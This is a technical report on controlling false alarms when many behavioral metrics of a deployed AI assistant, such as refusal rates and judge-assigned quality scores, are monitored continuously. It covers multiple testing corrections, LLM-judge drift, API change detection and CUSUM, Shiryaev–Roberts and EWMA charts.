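# Controlling false alarms when many metrics of a deployed AI model are monitored continuously

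## Why monitoring many metrics produces false alarms

Production monitoring means measuring an AI model's behavior in real use so that its operator notices changes. The operator chooses metrics, such as the share of requests the model refuses or the share of answers a classifier rates as toxic. Software computes each metric every hour or day and compares it with a baseline, often taken from a period when the model worked well. If the difference exceeds a threshold, the software raises an alarm.

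Ordinary software monitoring tracks crashes and slow responses, so it misses much of what can go wrong with a model. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026), a review of 94 academic and industry sources, points out that a system can stay online and return technically valid responses while its relevance, fairness or safety gets worse. Monitoring for such declines means tracking changes in a model's behavior across many outputs. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues) studies a different problem, judging whether a single output is unsafe.

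*From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (2025), a survey of machine-learning monitoring, reports that engineers typically set alert thresholds by individual judgment, such as a ten percent change in the share of premium accounts, and often record their reasons only in chat messages or personal notes. The survey also lists over-alerting as a known fault of two-sample tests, which check whether two batches of data come from the same distribution. Fifteen of the sources that Naveed and colleagues reviewed report trouble with alert quality and thresholds. There is little hard evidence on what works, since only nine of 78 sources that present a monitoring approach or tool evaluated it in live production.

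Better judgment would reduce some of this over-alerting, but much of it would happen even if every threshold worked exactly as intended, because small false alarm rates add up across many metrics.

### A deployment with 1,000 streams

Suppose a company tracks 40 metrics for its AI assistant. It splits its traffic into 25 segments, such as languages, customers and types of task, and computes every metric in every segment. That gives 1,000 streams, where a stream is the values of one metric in one segment over time.

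One of these metrics is the refusal rate on Spanish-language medical questions. The assistant gets 1,000 such questions a day and normally refuses 4% of them, or about 40, but today it refused 53. If each question is independent of the others, the daily count of refusals has a standard deviation of about 6.2.

A p-value is the usual way to express how odd that count is. *The ASA's Statement on p-Values* (Wasserstein and Lazar, 2016) informally defines it as the probability, under a specified statistical model, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. Here the model is that nothing has changed, and the p-value for 53 refusals is about 0.04. This does not mean there is a 4% chance that the stream is fine. Wasserstein and Lazar warn against that reading because a p-value is calculated by assuming the model is true, so it can't measure the probability that the model is true.

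A company that tests each stream daily at the 5% level raises an alarm whenever the p-value falls below 0.05. This threshold means that a stream whose behavior has not changed will trigger a false alarm on one day in twenty, on average. With 1,000 unchanged streams, the company gets about 50 false alarms a day.

Suppose the company loosens its limits to three standard deviations, the convention for factory control charts since the 1920s. If the data follow a normal distribution, an unchanged stream falls outside those limits 0.27% of the time. With 1,000 streams, that still produces an average of 2.7 false alarms a day if the company checks daily, and about 65 if it checks hourly. Correlation between the streams doesn't change these averages, but it makes the false alarms arrive in clumps.

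(An alarm about a real but trivial change is not "false" in this sense, though it can waste just as much of an engineer's time. With enough data, as Wasserstein and Lazar note, any effect can produce a small p-value, however tiny it is.)

### Many streams and repeated looks

The number of chances for a false alarm is the number of metrics multiplied by the number of times the company checks each one. A company can easily correct for one of these numbers and forget the other.

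Even a single metric can produce false alarms if it is checked repeatedly. In an article for the standards organization ASTM, Thomas Bzik imagines one instrument that takes a reading every four minutes, or 360 a day. Each reading has roughly a 1 in 370 chance of falling outside three-standard-deviation limits, so the instrument would produce nearly one false alarm a day.

Medical statisticians met the same problem in clinical trials, where data accumulate and each analysis includes all the earlier patients. *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis* (Gluud and Thorlund, 2025) recounts how McPherson explained it to doctors. Ten tests of the accumulating data, each at the 5% level, raise the chance of a false positive to nearly 20%. Testing at the 1.07% level each time brings that chance back to 5%. Ten tests at the 5% level on separate days of data would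 raise it to about 40%, because those tests share no data and each has an independent chance of a false positive.

McPherson's fix requires planning the number and timing of the looks in advance, which is possible in a trial. The company with the AI assistant can't do this because it intends to keep monitoring for as long as the assistant runs.

### Measuring the errors

Statisticians have several measures of a monitor's performance, and the same monitor can score very well on one and very badly on another.

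The average run length (ARL) is the expected time to the first alarm when nothing has changed. For a rule that treats each day separately, it is one divided by the daily chance of a false alarm, as the textbook chapter *Two Types of Errors When Using SPC* explains. One stream with three-standard-deviation limits therefore has an ARL of about 370 days. But if the streams in the company's whole system are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm on any given day is 93%, and the first one arrives after 1.07 days on average.

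The probability of false alarm (PFA) is the chance that a monitor *ever* raises an alarm when nothing has changed. For the single stream, it reaches 63% within a year. Over an unlimited future it is 100%, because a finite ARL, the average wait for a false alarm, means that one is certain to come eventually. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (Halme and Koivunen, 2026) uses the same name for a Bayesian quantity, the probability that the alarm comes before the change. Calculating it requires a probability distribution for the time of the change, which an operator may not have.

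Detection delay is the time between a real change and the alarm for it. Suppose the refusal rate in the Spanish medical stream rises from 4% to 5% and stays there. The upper three-standard-deviation limit is just below 59 refusals, and the changed stream has about an 11% chance of reaching 59 on any one day, so the average wait for an alarm is nine days. Testing at the 5% level would cut the wait to about three days but produce those 50 false alarms a day across the system.

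None of these numbers describes the set of streams that the system reports to an engineer. *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection* (Dandapanthula and Ramdas, 2025) points out that guaranteeing the ARL for each stream does not guarantee anything about that set. Two standard measures apply to the set as a whole.

- The family-wise error rate (FWER) is the probability that the reported set contains at least one false change. On a day when nothing has changed, it is 93% for the company's three-standard-deviation limits, and practically 100% at the 5% level.
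- The false discovery rate (FDR) is the expected share of reported changes that are false, counted as zero when there are no reports. Say that ten of the 1,000 streams really have changed and that the 5% test catches them all. The other 990 contribute about 50 false alarms, so some 83% of the reports are false.

Both measures also depend on when someone reads the list. A stopping time is a rule for when to stop or report that uses only the data seen so far. For example, "the first day that five streams are over their limits" is a stopping time, but "the day the refusal rate hits its peak for the year" is not, because nobody can recognize the peak until the year is over. People look hardest at a dashboard when it looks alarming, and Dandapanthula and Ramdas stress that an error guarantee for each fixed date can fail when the data determine the date. This report later describes how they reconcile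 a finite ARL with FDR control.

### Bonferroni and Benjamini–Hochberg

The oldest remedy for many simultaneous tests is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the acceptable error rate by the number of tests and uses the result as the threshold for each test. For an FWER of 5% across 1,000 streams, a stream raises an alarm only if its p-value is at most 0.05/1,000, or 0.00005. The correction works however the streams depend on one another, because the chance of at least one false alarm can't exceed the sum of the individual chances.

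It also delays the detection of real changes. The Spanish medical stream would now need 66 refusals in a day to trigger an alarm, up from 53. If its refusal rate rose from 4% to 5%, it would take more than two months on average to have such a day.

Benjamini and Hochberg (1995), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, argued that researchers often don't need protection this strict. If one false finding would wreck the whole conclusion, then controlling the FWER makes sense. But in a screening problem, where each finding goes on to a further check, what matters is that false leads don't swamp the people doing the checking. An engineer triaging alerts is in roughly that position. (An alarm that automatically rolls back the model is another matter, since a single false one does damage.)

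Their procedure controls the FDR at a chosen level *q*, across *m* tests, as follows:

1. Compute a p-value for each test and sort them from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the smallest with *q*/*m*, the next with 2*q*/*m*, and in general the *k*-th smallest with *kq*/*m*.
3. Find the largest *k* for which the *k*-th p-value is at or below its limit.
4. Report the tests with the *k* smallest p-values, even if some of them missed their own limits along the way.

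Benjamini and Hochberg give an example with 15 comparisons from a trial of two heart-attack treatments. Nine of the p-values are below 0.05. The Bonferroni correction lowers the limit to 0.05/15, about 0.0033, and only three p-values fall below it. Under the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, four results are significant. The fourth is the reduction in deaths, which has a p-value of 0.0095 and a limit of 4 × 0.05/15, about 0.013.

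The advantage of Benjamini–Hochberg over Bonferroni grows with the number of real changes. If ten of the company's streams have changed and all have p-values below 0.0005, Benjamini–Hochberg reports all ten, while Bonferroni reports only those below 0.00005. When only one stream has changed, both methods usually apply the same limit to it.

The 1995 proof assumes independent test statistics, but 40 metrics computed on the same traffic are not independent. The procedure also assumes that the full list of hypotheses is known in advance and that all the p-values are available at once. The company can meet that condition on any one day, but it will have another thousand p-values the next day. When nothing has changed, the FDR equals the FWER, so even a valid daily procedure at 5% can produce false alarms on about 18 days a year.

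If the company also applied Bonferroni across days, it would have to correct for 365,000 tests over a year of daily checks. The table compares the options, assuming that days are independent and using the Spanish medical stream for the delays.

| Alarm rule for each stream, checked daily | False alarms per day in 1,000 unchanged streams | ARL of one stream | Average delay when refusals rise from 4% to 5% |
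|---|---|---|---|
| p-value below 0.05 | 50 | 20 days | 3 days |
| Three standard deviations | 2.7 | 370 days | 9 days |
| Bonferroni across streams | 0.05 | 20,000 days | over 2 months |
| Bonferroni across streams and one year of days | 0.00014 | 7.3 million days | over 2 years |

In the last row, the expected delay is longer than the year that the correction covers. This is partly because all four rules ignore data from previous days. A refusal rate that stays slightly high for three weeks is much stronger evidence of a real change than one slightly high day, and methods such as CUSUM use this by adding up evidence over time.

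### A simulated month without drift

The calculations so far assume that each test's actual false-alarm rate matches its stated rate. *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf* (Singh, 2026) checked this for five common drift detectors, which are tools that compare incoming data with a reference set. The study simulated 30 days of monitoring on the Adult Income dataset, a public table of about 30,000 people with 14 features each. Each day's batch was a random sample from the reference data, so every alarm was false. The study repeated each configuration with five random seeds.

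The population stability index (PSI), a popular measure in credit scoring, performed worst. It sorts values into bins, multiplies the difference between each bin's new share and its reference share by the logarithm of their ratio, and adds up the results. Singh used ten bins and the standard industry threshold of 0.2. PSI raised false alarms on all 30 days with batches of 50 records, on 29 days with 100 records, on 12.2 with 150, on 1.6 with 200, and on none with 300 or more.

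The number of features and the number of days stayed the same, so multiplicity can't explain the drop. The problem is that the threshold is fixed regardless of sample size. Under the usual large-sample approximation, sampling noise alone gives an average PSI of about 0.18 with ten bins and a batch of 50, which is already close to the threshold. Splitting traffic into segments makes this worse because it turns one large sample into many small ones.

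The other four detectors raised false alarms on far fewer days, at most three in any configuration. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares whole distributions at once, averaged at most 0.4 false-alarm days out of 30. But in a separate experiment, it detected none of the changes that Singh planted, including a 20-year shift in people's ages. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares one feature at a time, had about as few false alarms and detected that shift on 90% of the days.

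Singh writes that the Bonferroni correction substantially reduces false alarms, but the paper's false-positive table gives identical counts with and without it, for all three detectors to which Singh applied it and at all ten batch sizes. The corrected threshold is also wrong, because 0.05 divided by 14 is about 0.0036, not 0.007. Even the supposedly uncorrected counts look too low, since a single 5% test run daily should produce about 1.5 false-alarm days a month and none of the three detectors averaged more than 0.6. The experiment is decent evidence against using PSI on small batches, but it can't be used to judge Bonferroni's effect on false alarms.

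## Turning a model's behavior into streams that can be monitored

To chart its assistant's behavior, a company first has to turn conversations into numbers. *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) describes each interaction as the prompt with its context, the model's response, and any feedback that follows, such as a user's correction or a tool's output. A scoring function takes these, along with the earlier history if it matters, and returns one number. For refusals on Spanish-language medical questions, for example, the number is 1 if the assistant refused and 0 if it answered. The average of a day's scores is that day's refusal rate.

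The score can come from a rule, a classifier, a language model acting as a judge, or a person. Rules take little compute but depend on wording. AI Watchman, a public system that tracks refusals, counts a response as a refusal if it contains a listed phrase such as "I can't comply with". Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) report in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* that the move from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5 required an almost entirely new list. With the old list, the measured refusal rate would have dropped partly because GPT-5 words its refusals differently.

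A classifier depends less on exact phrases, but its categories may not match the operator's. OpenAI's moderation classifier, for example, flagged a Wikipedia passage about Joe Biden's family that described a fatal car accident. A judge can grade qualities such as helpfulness, which no phrase list captures. According to *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026), a strong judge costs about $1.56 per thousand responses and a weaker one 20 cents. Human grades are usually the standard for the other methods, but human graders are slow and expensive, so a company can rarely use them for more than a small sample.

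### Late labels

Some scores can't be computed until an outcome is known. A bank learns days or weeks later whether a card payment was fraudulent, and a hospital may wait years to learn whether a prediction about a patient was right. Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, calls this wait the blind period, and it adds to the detection delay. If the company's reviewers take two weeks to decide whether each refusal was justified, a change that would trigger an alarm after nine days with immediate labels triggers it after 23 days.

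*Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) tested the effect of late labels on a detector that raises an alarm when a classifier's precision, the share of its positive predictions that are correct, falls more than 5% below baseline. When labels came a week late, the alarm was also a week late. When they came a month late, the detector raised no alarm before the simulation ended, but it had little time to do so because the delay took up 18 of the simulation's 20 steps.

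An operator can avoid waiting for labels by monitoring a model's inputs instead of its errors, but the two don't always change together. Solozobov planted changes in a dataset of about 590,000 transactions. The label-free checks caught the changes that altered the inputs but missed those that altered only the relationship between the inputs and fraud. Such checks can also raise alarms about shifts that don't affect accuracy.

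*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) combines a few true labels with many machine-made ones. Suppose an automated judge marks 6% of 10,000 responses as wrong. On another 200 responses, the judge marks 7% as wrong and people mark 5%. The judge seems to be two points too harsh, so the corrected estimate is 4%. This estimate is unbiased even if the judge is poor, although a poor judge makes it noisier. People have to keep grading some responses in every period because the judge's bias may change.

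### When the judge changes

A company that uses a judge through another firm's API may not know when that firm updates the judge. If the new version grades more harshly, quality scores drop and the product appears to have got worse.

Li's solution is to use 200 anchors, fixed responses that people have already graded. After every few live responses, the current judge scores one of the anchors again. Changes to the product can't affect the anchors, so if the gap between the judge's scores and the human grades moves, the judge has changed. The method measures the evidence for such a change with an e-process, which stays valid however often someone checks it. If the anchors trigger an alarm before the product's scores do, or within a set number of responses afterwards, the method attributes the change to the judge.

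Li tested this on two real changes, using 60 simulated streams for each condition. Replacing the judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, with Gemini 3.5 Flash raised average scores by at most 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. The anchors revealed the change in all 60 streams of assistant responses and in 50 of 60 streams of summaries, after roughly 500 responses. The method never attributed the change to the product, but this was an easy test because the product monitor could detect only falling scores and the new judge gave higher ones.

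Telling the original judge to grade more strictly made a harder test, because it lowered most scores and so imitated a worse product. The method correctly blamed the judge in 110 of 120 streams of assistant responses and in all 120 streams of summaries. (Li's text gives the second figure as 240 of 240, but the table has 120 streams.)

With too few anchors, the method can attribute changes in the judge to the product. It did so for 48 of 60 simulated judge changes with 50 anchors and one re-scoring every 20 responses, and for none of them with 200 anchors and one re-scoring every five responses.

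Li also ran an ordinary z-test at the 5% level on recent anchor scores after each new score. The test raised a false alarm in 75% of the streams of assistant responses in which nothing had changed. This is McPherson's problem of repeated looks, with up to 240 looks instead of ten.

*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) compares how the old and new versions of three judges scored the same machine-learning research proposals. Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5 by about 0.3 standard deviations, and recalibration can correct that kind of shift in the average. Mistral Small 3.2 failed in a worse way, which an average can hide. It wrote a specific critique of each proposal but gave 93% of them the same score. A stream built on that judge would look stable because its scores would hardly change even if the product did. Zhang and Yang propose auditing a new judge with about 200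 calls on known items before it takes over.

A judge can also become less accurate without changing. *PromptOps* (2026) describes judges that come to agree less with human graders because the conversations they grade have changed. Detecting this requires fresh human grades on current conversations, since fixed anchors don't reflect changes in traffic.

### Live traffic and fixed prompts

The scores described so far come from live traffic, so they reflect what users experience. But they can shift because the model changed, its users changed, or both.

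Suppose 10% of the Spanish medical questions are about drug doses, and the assistant refuses 22% of those but only 2% of the rest, for an overall refusal rate of 4%. If a flu outbreak raises the share of dosing questions to 15%, the overall rate rises to 5% even though the assistant treats every question as before. An alarm would correctly signal the rise but misleadingly suggest that the model had changed. Putting dosing questions in their own segment would solve this, but it would add streams and therefore more chances for a false alarm.

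The alternative is to send the model the same prompts repeatedly. Changes in users then can't affect the result, but problems that appear only on other prompts go undetected. In 2025, several bugs made Anthropic's Claude models worse for some users, and the company's evaluations didn't capture the problem. Anthropic said this was partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes (quoted in Willison, 2025). The company also had trouble studying the live conversations, because its privacy controls limit engineers' access to them.

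The prompts also have to go through the product that people use. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces a later set of complaints to three changes that affected its coding tool and two related products but not its API, so test prompts sent directly to the API would not have revealed the problems.

Comparing answers to the same fixed prompts also removes much of the noise. Suppose an assistant is given a set of 1,000 Spanish medical questions. It always refuses 30, never refuses 950, and refuses each of the other 20 half the time, so it averages 40 refusals per run.

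If the company drew 1,000 new questions a day from traffic with this mix, the difference between two days' refusal counts would have a standard deviation of about 8.8. Much of that variation comes from which questions are drawn, since some days include more of the questions that the assistant always refuses. If the company sends the same 1,000 questions each day, only the results for the 20 borderline ones can vary, and the standard deviation falls to about 3.2. A rise of ten refusals, from 4% to 5%, is then more than three standard deviations instead of about one.

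Real models can be about this consistent. Across several rounds of AI Watchman's queries, GPT-4.1 switched between refusing and answering on 173 of 3,121 pages. But the extra precision applies only to the questions in the set, which may not resemble what users ask.

### AI Watchman's charts

AI Watchman prompts models to repeat 3,121 Wikipedia pages, which cover 421 social issues in 52 categories, and plots the share that each model refuses. It queries the chat models every two weeks. Overall refusal rates ranged from 1.2% to 3.9%.

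The system has no alarm rule. It publishes the charts, and people look for spikes. In early September 2025, GPT-5's refusal rate in the abortion category jumped from 0% to 20%, but the jump came from just two pages. GPT-4.1's rate in the same category rose to 30% soon afterwards, so Dai and colleagues sent it some of the pages another 100 times each. It refused "History of abortion" every time and "Anti-abortion movements" 75 of the 100 times, although it had not refused the second page in the regular rounds. It never refused "Skilled worker", an unrelated control page.

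Dai and colleagues conclude that refusals of abortion-related pages probably did increase. The reruns are good evidence that GPT-4.1 was refusing these pages in September, but weaker evidence of a change, because nobody had sent the pages 100 times in August. If a model refuses a page 75% of the time, a single query still has a one in four chance of getting an answer. A category's refusal rate can therefore jump with no change in the model, and with 52 categories on each chart, at least one will often have an unusual rate in a given week by chance.

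The measurement also changed partway through. From August 15, 2025, the system shortened and retried pages that a GPT model had refused as too long, which can lower the refusal rate even if the model hasn't changed. Repeating every query would reduce the noise, but a single round on GPT-5 cost between $150 and $210.

### Detecting any change behind an API

Testing only whether a model has changed costs far less than measuring qualities that users care about. To produce each token (a word or part of a word), a language model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Some APIs return the logarithms of the highest probabilities.

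Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send the single letter "x", ask for one token in return, and record these log-probabilities. The values fluctuate even when the model stays the same, because the arithmetic depends slightly on the hardware and on other users' requests. The method therefore compares two groups of responses with a permutation test:

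1. Average each token's log-probability within each group.
2. Find the absolute difference between the two averages for each token, and take the mean of these differences over all the tokens.
3. Pool the responses, split them at random into two new groups, and calculate the same statistic. Repeat this many times.
4. The p-value is the share of random splits whose statistic is at least as large as the original one.

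In tests on deliberately altered models, this method could detect changes as small as one step of fine-tuning. Hourly monitoring would cost about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 and $332 for two other methods.

Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 189 endpoints, each a single model served by a single provider, every hour for more than four months. Testing at the 5% level would have produced about 227 false alarms a day even if no endpoint had changed. They used a much stricter rule, which compares the latest 24 responses with the previous 24 and flags a change only if the statistic is above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above that endpoint's recent average. The absolute limit screens out tiny shifts on very steady endpoints, while the relative limit keeps naturally noisy endpoints from triggering constant alarms.

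The rule flagged 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, but nobody knows how many were real. The team asked four providers about earlier suspected changes. Two didn't reply, and two said they couldn't share details. The rule has no stated false alarm rate, and its limit of 12 standard deviations may well have missed smaller changes.

Only 23% of the working endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, return log-probabilities. B3IT, a change-detection method from *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026), needs only the response text. It uses prompts for which two or more tokens are nearly tied as the most likely output.

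At temperature zero, a model should always pick its top token. Most prompts then produce the same answer every time, and a small change to the model usually won't alter it. But when a prompt's top tokens are nearly tied, tiny fluctuations decide the answer, and even a small change to the model can make the same token come out every time. B3IT finds such prompts by sending many short ones three times each and keeping those that get more than one answer.

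The team monitored 53 endpoints daily for 23 days, usually with five prompts per endpoint and three new samples per prompt. Three samples are so few that, if two tokens tie exactly, all three will match a quarter of the time even when nothing has changed.

The team dealt with this by requiring changes to persist. For each prompt, they measured how far the distribution of new answers was from the original one, on a scale from 0 to 1, and then averaged the distances across prompts. A change counted only if the average stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above it for at least as long. Eight endpoints met this condition. The changelog of one provider, Together AI, confirmed one of the eight changes, showing that the company had redirected requests for a Mistral model to an entirely different model. The persistence rule protects against one-day flukes, but confirming any change takes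 at least four days.

*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes Stability Monitor, which sends many more requests, using 800 short ones from a fixed set of prompts to produce one "fingerprint" of an endpoint. It converts the responses into vectors, measures the distance between the new and baseline responses to each prompt, and adds up the distances. Its permutation test shuffles responses only within the same prompt, which keeps the comparison paired by prompt. The monitor uses e-values to combine the evidence from successive fingerprints. Once the combined evidence passes a threshold, the monitor records a change event and makes the latest fingerprint the new baseline.

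In controlled tests with hourly fingerprints, the monitor caught most changes at the next fingerprint, including a new model version and a switch to lower numerical precision. The exception was lowering the temperature from 0.7 to 0.6, which took 18 fingerprints to detect. With a fingerprint every four hours, that would be three days. Leshin and colleagues give no false alarm rate, and they left each endpoint unchanged for only a few fingerprints before altering it, so the tests are much better evidence about detection than about false alarms.

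### Real changes that do no harm

In November 2025, Stability Monitor compared several providers of the same model, Kimi-K2. DeepInfra's endpoint triggered a change event at nearly every fingerprint, while the endpoint run by Moonshot, the model's developer, triggered none. This difference makes it more likely that DeepInfra's responses really varied between fingerprints than that the threshold was badly chosen. Leshin and colleagues point out that a provider may spread requests across different kinds of machines, in which case there may be no single stable behavior to use as a baseline.

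A month later, the monitor flagged an endpoint run by another provider, Parasail. The company confirmed that it had switched hardware providers after a machine failed. The distribution of responses had changed, so this was not a false alarm. Chauvin and colleagues argue that any systematic change can affect reproducibility and that providers should disclose it. A researcher trying to repeat an experiment would probably want to know about the change, but an engineer whose refusal and error rates hadn't moved probably wouldn't want an urgent alert about it.

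No threshold can settle this, because the researcher and the engineer care about different streams. Chauvin and colleagues suggest letting the cheap test trigger a more thorough one. After a flag, the company could resend its fixed set of Spanish medical questions and alert an engineer only if the refusal rate had changed. It could also build a tolerance into the alarm, as Zhang and colleagues do by ignoring any rise in the average error within a chosen margin.

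## How CUSUM and related charts detect a change in one stream

The company's three-standard-deviation rule is a Shewhart chart, a type of control chart that Walter Shewhart introduced in 1924. It compares each new value with fixed limits and ignores earlier values. This works well for large, sudden changes. Xie, Zou and colleagues explain in their survey of the field, *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021), that no rule with the same false alarm rate is more likely to catch a change on the first observation after it.

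A chart that checks each value separately is slow to detect small, lasting shifts because it doesn't combine evidence across observations. If a stream's average rises by one standard deviation, each value has about a 2.3% chance of falling outside the limits, so the average wait for an alarm is 44 observations.

CUSUM, short for "cumulative sum", adds up evidence of a change from one observation to the next. The statistician E. S. Page proposed it in 1954 for inspecting factory output.

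### Deriving CUSUM from the likelihood ratio

Suppose the company's assistant gets 1,000 billing questions a day and normally refuses 2% of them. The company wants an alarm if the refusal rate rises to 3%.

The likelihood ratio of a response is its probability if the refusal rate is 3%, divided by its probability if the rate is still 2%. This is 0.03/0.02, or 1.5, for a refusal and 0.97/0.98, or about 0.99, for an answer. A refusal is therefore modest evidence that the rate has risen, and an answer is very weak evidence that it hasn't.

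If the responses are independent, their combined likelihood ratio is the product of the individual ratios, so its logarithm is the sum of their logarithms. Each refusal adds 0.405 to the sum and each answer subtracts 0.0103, so about 40 answers cancel one refusal. The sum therefore drifts down at a 2% refusal rate, where there are 49 answers for every refusal, and up at 3%, where there are only about 32. The textbook chapter *Change Detection Algorithms* bases all its detectors on the fact that the log-likelihood ratio is negative on average before a change and positive after it.

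A plain running sum would still make a poor detector. After 100 normal days it would stand at about −194, and a 3% refusal rate would need 88 days just to bring it back to zero. CUSUM avoids this by restarting from zero whenever the sum falls below zero:

new *W* = max(0, old *W* + log-likelihood ratio)

The chart raises an alarm when *W* reaches a threshold. Page thought of this as a series of tests, each continuing until the evidence favors either "changed" or "not changed". After every "not changed", a new test begins. *W* also equals the largest total of evidence over all possible starting times of a change, so the last restart gives an estimate of when the change began. This estimate can help an engineer work out which update caused the change.

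The table shows ten invented days, with the refusal rate rising to 3% on day 6. A day's log-likelihood ratio is 0.4157 times the number of refusals, minus 10.26, so it is positive on days with at least 25 refusals. The threshold is 6.91, the logarithm of 1,000.

| Day | Refusals in 1,000 responses | Log-likelihood ratio | *W* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 | −2.36 | 0 |
| 2 | 22 | −1.11 | 0 |
| 3 | 27 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
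| 4 | 17 | −3.19 | 0 |
| 5 | 21 | −1.53 | 0 |
| 6 | 29 | 1.80 | 1.80 |
| 7 | 26 | 0.55 | 2.35 |
| 8 | 33 | 3.46 | 5.81 |
| 9 | 28 | 1.38 | 7.19 (alarm) |
| 10 | 31 | 2.63 | 9.82 |

CUSUM raises the alarm on day 9, the fourth day of the higher rate. A Shewhart chart with an upper limit of 33.3 refusals raises no alarm in the ten days, although the count on day 8 comes close to the limit. The 27 refusals on day 3 were due to chance, and the low count on day 4 cancelled their effect. *W* was last at zero on day 5, which correctly dates the start of the change to day 6.

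### Shiryaev–Roberts and EWMA charts

The Shiryaev–Roberts (SR) chart uses the same likelihood ratios. CUSUM keeps only the best-supported starting time, while SR adds up the evidence over all of them. It works with the ratios themselves instead of their logarithms:

new *R* = (1 + old *R*) × likelihood ratio

The 1 stands for the possibility that the change began with the newest observation. On the invented data, *R* is about 509 on day 8 and 2,000 on day 9, so a threshold of 1,000 triggers the SR alarm on day 9, the same day as CUSUM's.

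The exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) chart doesn't need a likelihood ratio at all, so the operator doesn't have to describe the data after the change. It smooths the values and raises an alarm when the smoothed value is too far from the baseline:

new *Z* = *λ* × new value + (1 − *λ*) × old *Z*

The weight *λ* is between 0 and 1. At *λ* = 1 the chart is a Shewhart chart, and smaller weights give older observations more influence. For an ARL of 500, *Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Control Schemes* (Lucas and Saccucci, 1990) recommends a weight of about 0.12 to 0.15 to detect a shift of one standard deviation, and about 0.36 for a shift of two.

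With *λ* = 0.25 and limits at three standard deviations of *Z*, the upper limit for the billing stream is 25.0 refusals. *Z* reaches 26.0 on day 8, one day before the CUSUM alarm. The earlier alarm doesn't show that EWMA is the better chart, because its limits allow more frequent false alarms, with an ARL of about 500 days for normally distributed data, while the CUSUM threshold guarantees at least 1,000.

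A fairer comparison uses charts with similar ARLs. The next table shows the average number of observations before an alarm for normally distributed data. The Shewhart figures come from *Using ARL (Average Run Length) to determine the performance of a control chart*, a guide by the statistics software company JMP, and the others come from Lucas and Saccucci. The CUSUM and EWMA charts are designed for a shift of one standard deviation.

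| Shift, in standard deviations | Shewhart | CUSUM | EWMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the ARL) | 370 | 465 | 465 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 38 | 33 |
| 1 | 44 | 10.4 | 10.1 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| 4 | 1.2 | 2.0 | 2.1 |

CUSUM and EWMA detect the small shifts about four times as fast as the Shewhart chart, and they raise fewer false alarms. The Shewhart chart is faster for shifts above roughly 2.5 standard deviations, because a single extreme value can trigger it. An operator who wants to catch both small and large shifts can run both kinds of chart. Lucas and Saccucci suggest adding Shewhart limits to an EWMA chart at 4 to 4.5 standard deviations, which is wide enough to add few false alarms.

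One comparison found little practical difference between CUSUM and EWMA. One weakness of EWMA is that it has no restart. In the rare case that *Z* is near its lower limit when the average rises, it has to climb all the way to the upper limit, and the average delay in detecting a shift of one standard deviation grows from 10.1 observations to 13.3.

### What the threshold guarantees

A higher threshold means fewer false alarms but longer delays. Xie and colleagues show this trade-off on a simulated stream whose average rises by a tenth of a standard deviation at observation 500. With a threshold of 2, CUSUM detects the rise 60 observations later. A threshold of 1 would detect it sooner but would produce a false alarm at observation 112.

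There is a simple way to choose a threshold that guarantees a given ARL. As Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo explain in *E-detectors* (2023), a likelihood-ratio threshold of 1,000 makes the ARL at least 1,000 observations. The SR chart shows why:

1. When nothing has changed, the likelihood ratio of a new observation is one on average. The expected value of *R* therefore grows by one with each observation.
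2. It follows that the expected value of *R* at the time of the alarm equals the expected time to the alarm.
3. *R* is at least 1,000 when the alarm comes, so the expected time must be at least 1,000 observations.

The guarantee applies to CUSUM too, because the largest term in a sum of positive terms can't exceed the sum. (E-detectors, which a later section covers, extend the argument to data whose distribution nobody knows exactly.)

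The real ARL is often much longer than the guaranteed one. The CUSUM chart in the second table has a threshold of 5, which corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 148 and so guarantees an ARL of at least 148, but its real ARL is 465. An operator who can simulate normal data well can therefore use a lower threshold and detect changes sooner.

A chart with an ARL of 1,000 days can raise a false alarm long before day 1,000. Xie and colleagues note that the time to a false alarm roughly follows an exponential distribution when the threshold is high, and Lucas and Saccucci found nearly the same pattern for EWMA charts. Under that distribution, the chance of a false alarm is about 3% in the first month and 31% in the first year, and half of such charts will have raised one by day 693. If the company ran a chart like this on each of 1,000 unchanged streams, it would get about one false alarm a day.

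### How long detection takes

The delay after a change depends partly on luck, because the alarm comes sooner if *W* is already above zero when the change begins. Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for Reacting to a Change in Distribution*, removed the luck by measuring the average delay when the change comes at the worst possible time, following the worst possible data.

CUSUM's worst-case delay occurs when *W* is at zero as the change begins, so it is easy to calculate or simulate. Lorden proved that CUSUM has the shortest worst-case delay of any chart in the limit of very rare false alarms, and later researchers proved this for any required ARL. The proofs assume that the observations are independent and that the operator knows their distribution before and after the change.

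The size of the delay depends on how much evidence each observation supplies. The average log-likelihood ratio after the change is called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and its unit is the nat when the logarithms are natural ones. Since *W* climbs by this amount per observation on average, the delay is roughly

log(threshold) / Kullback–Leibler divergence

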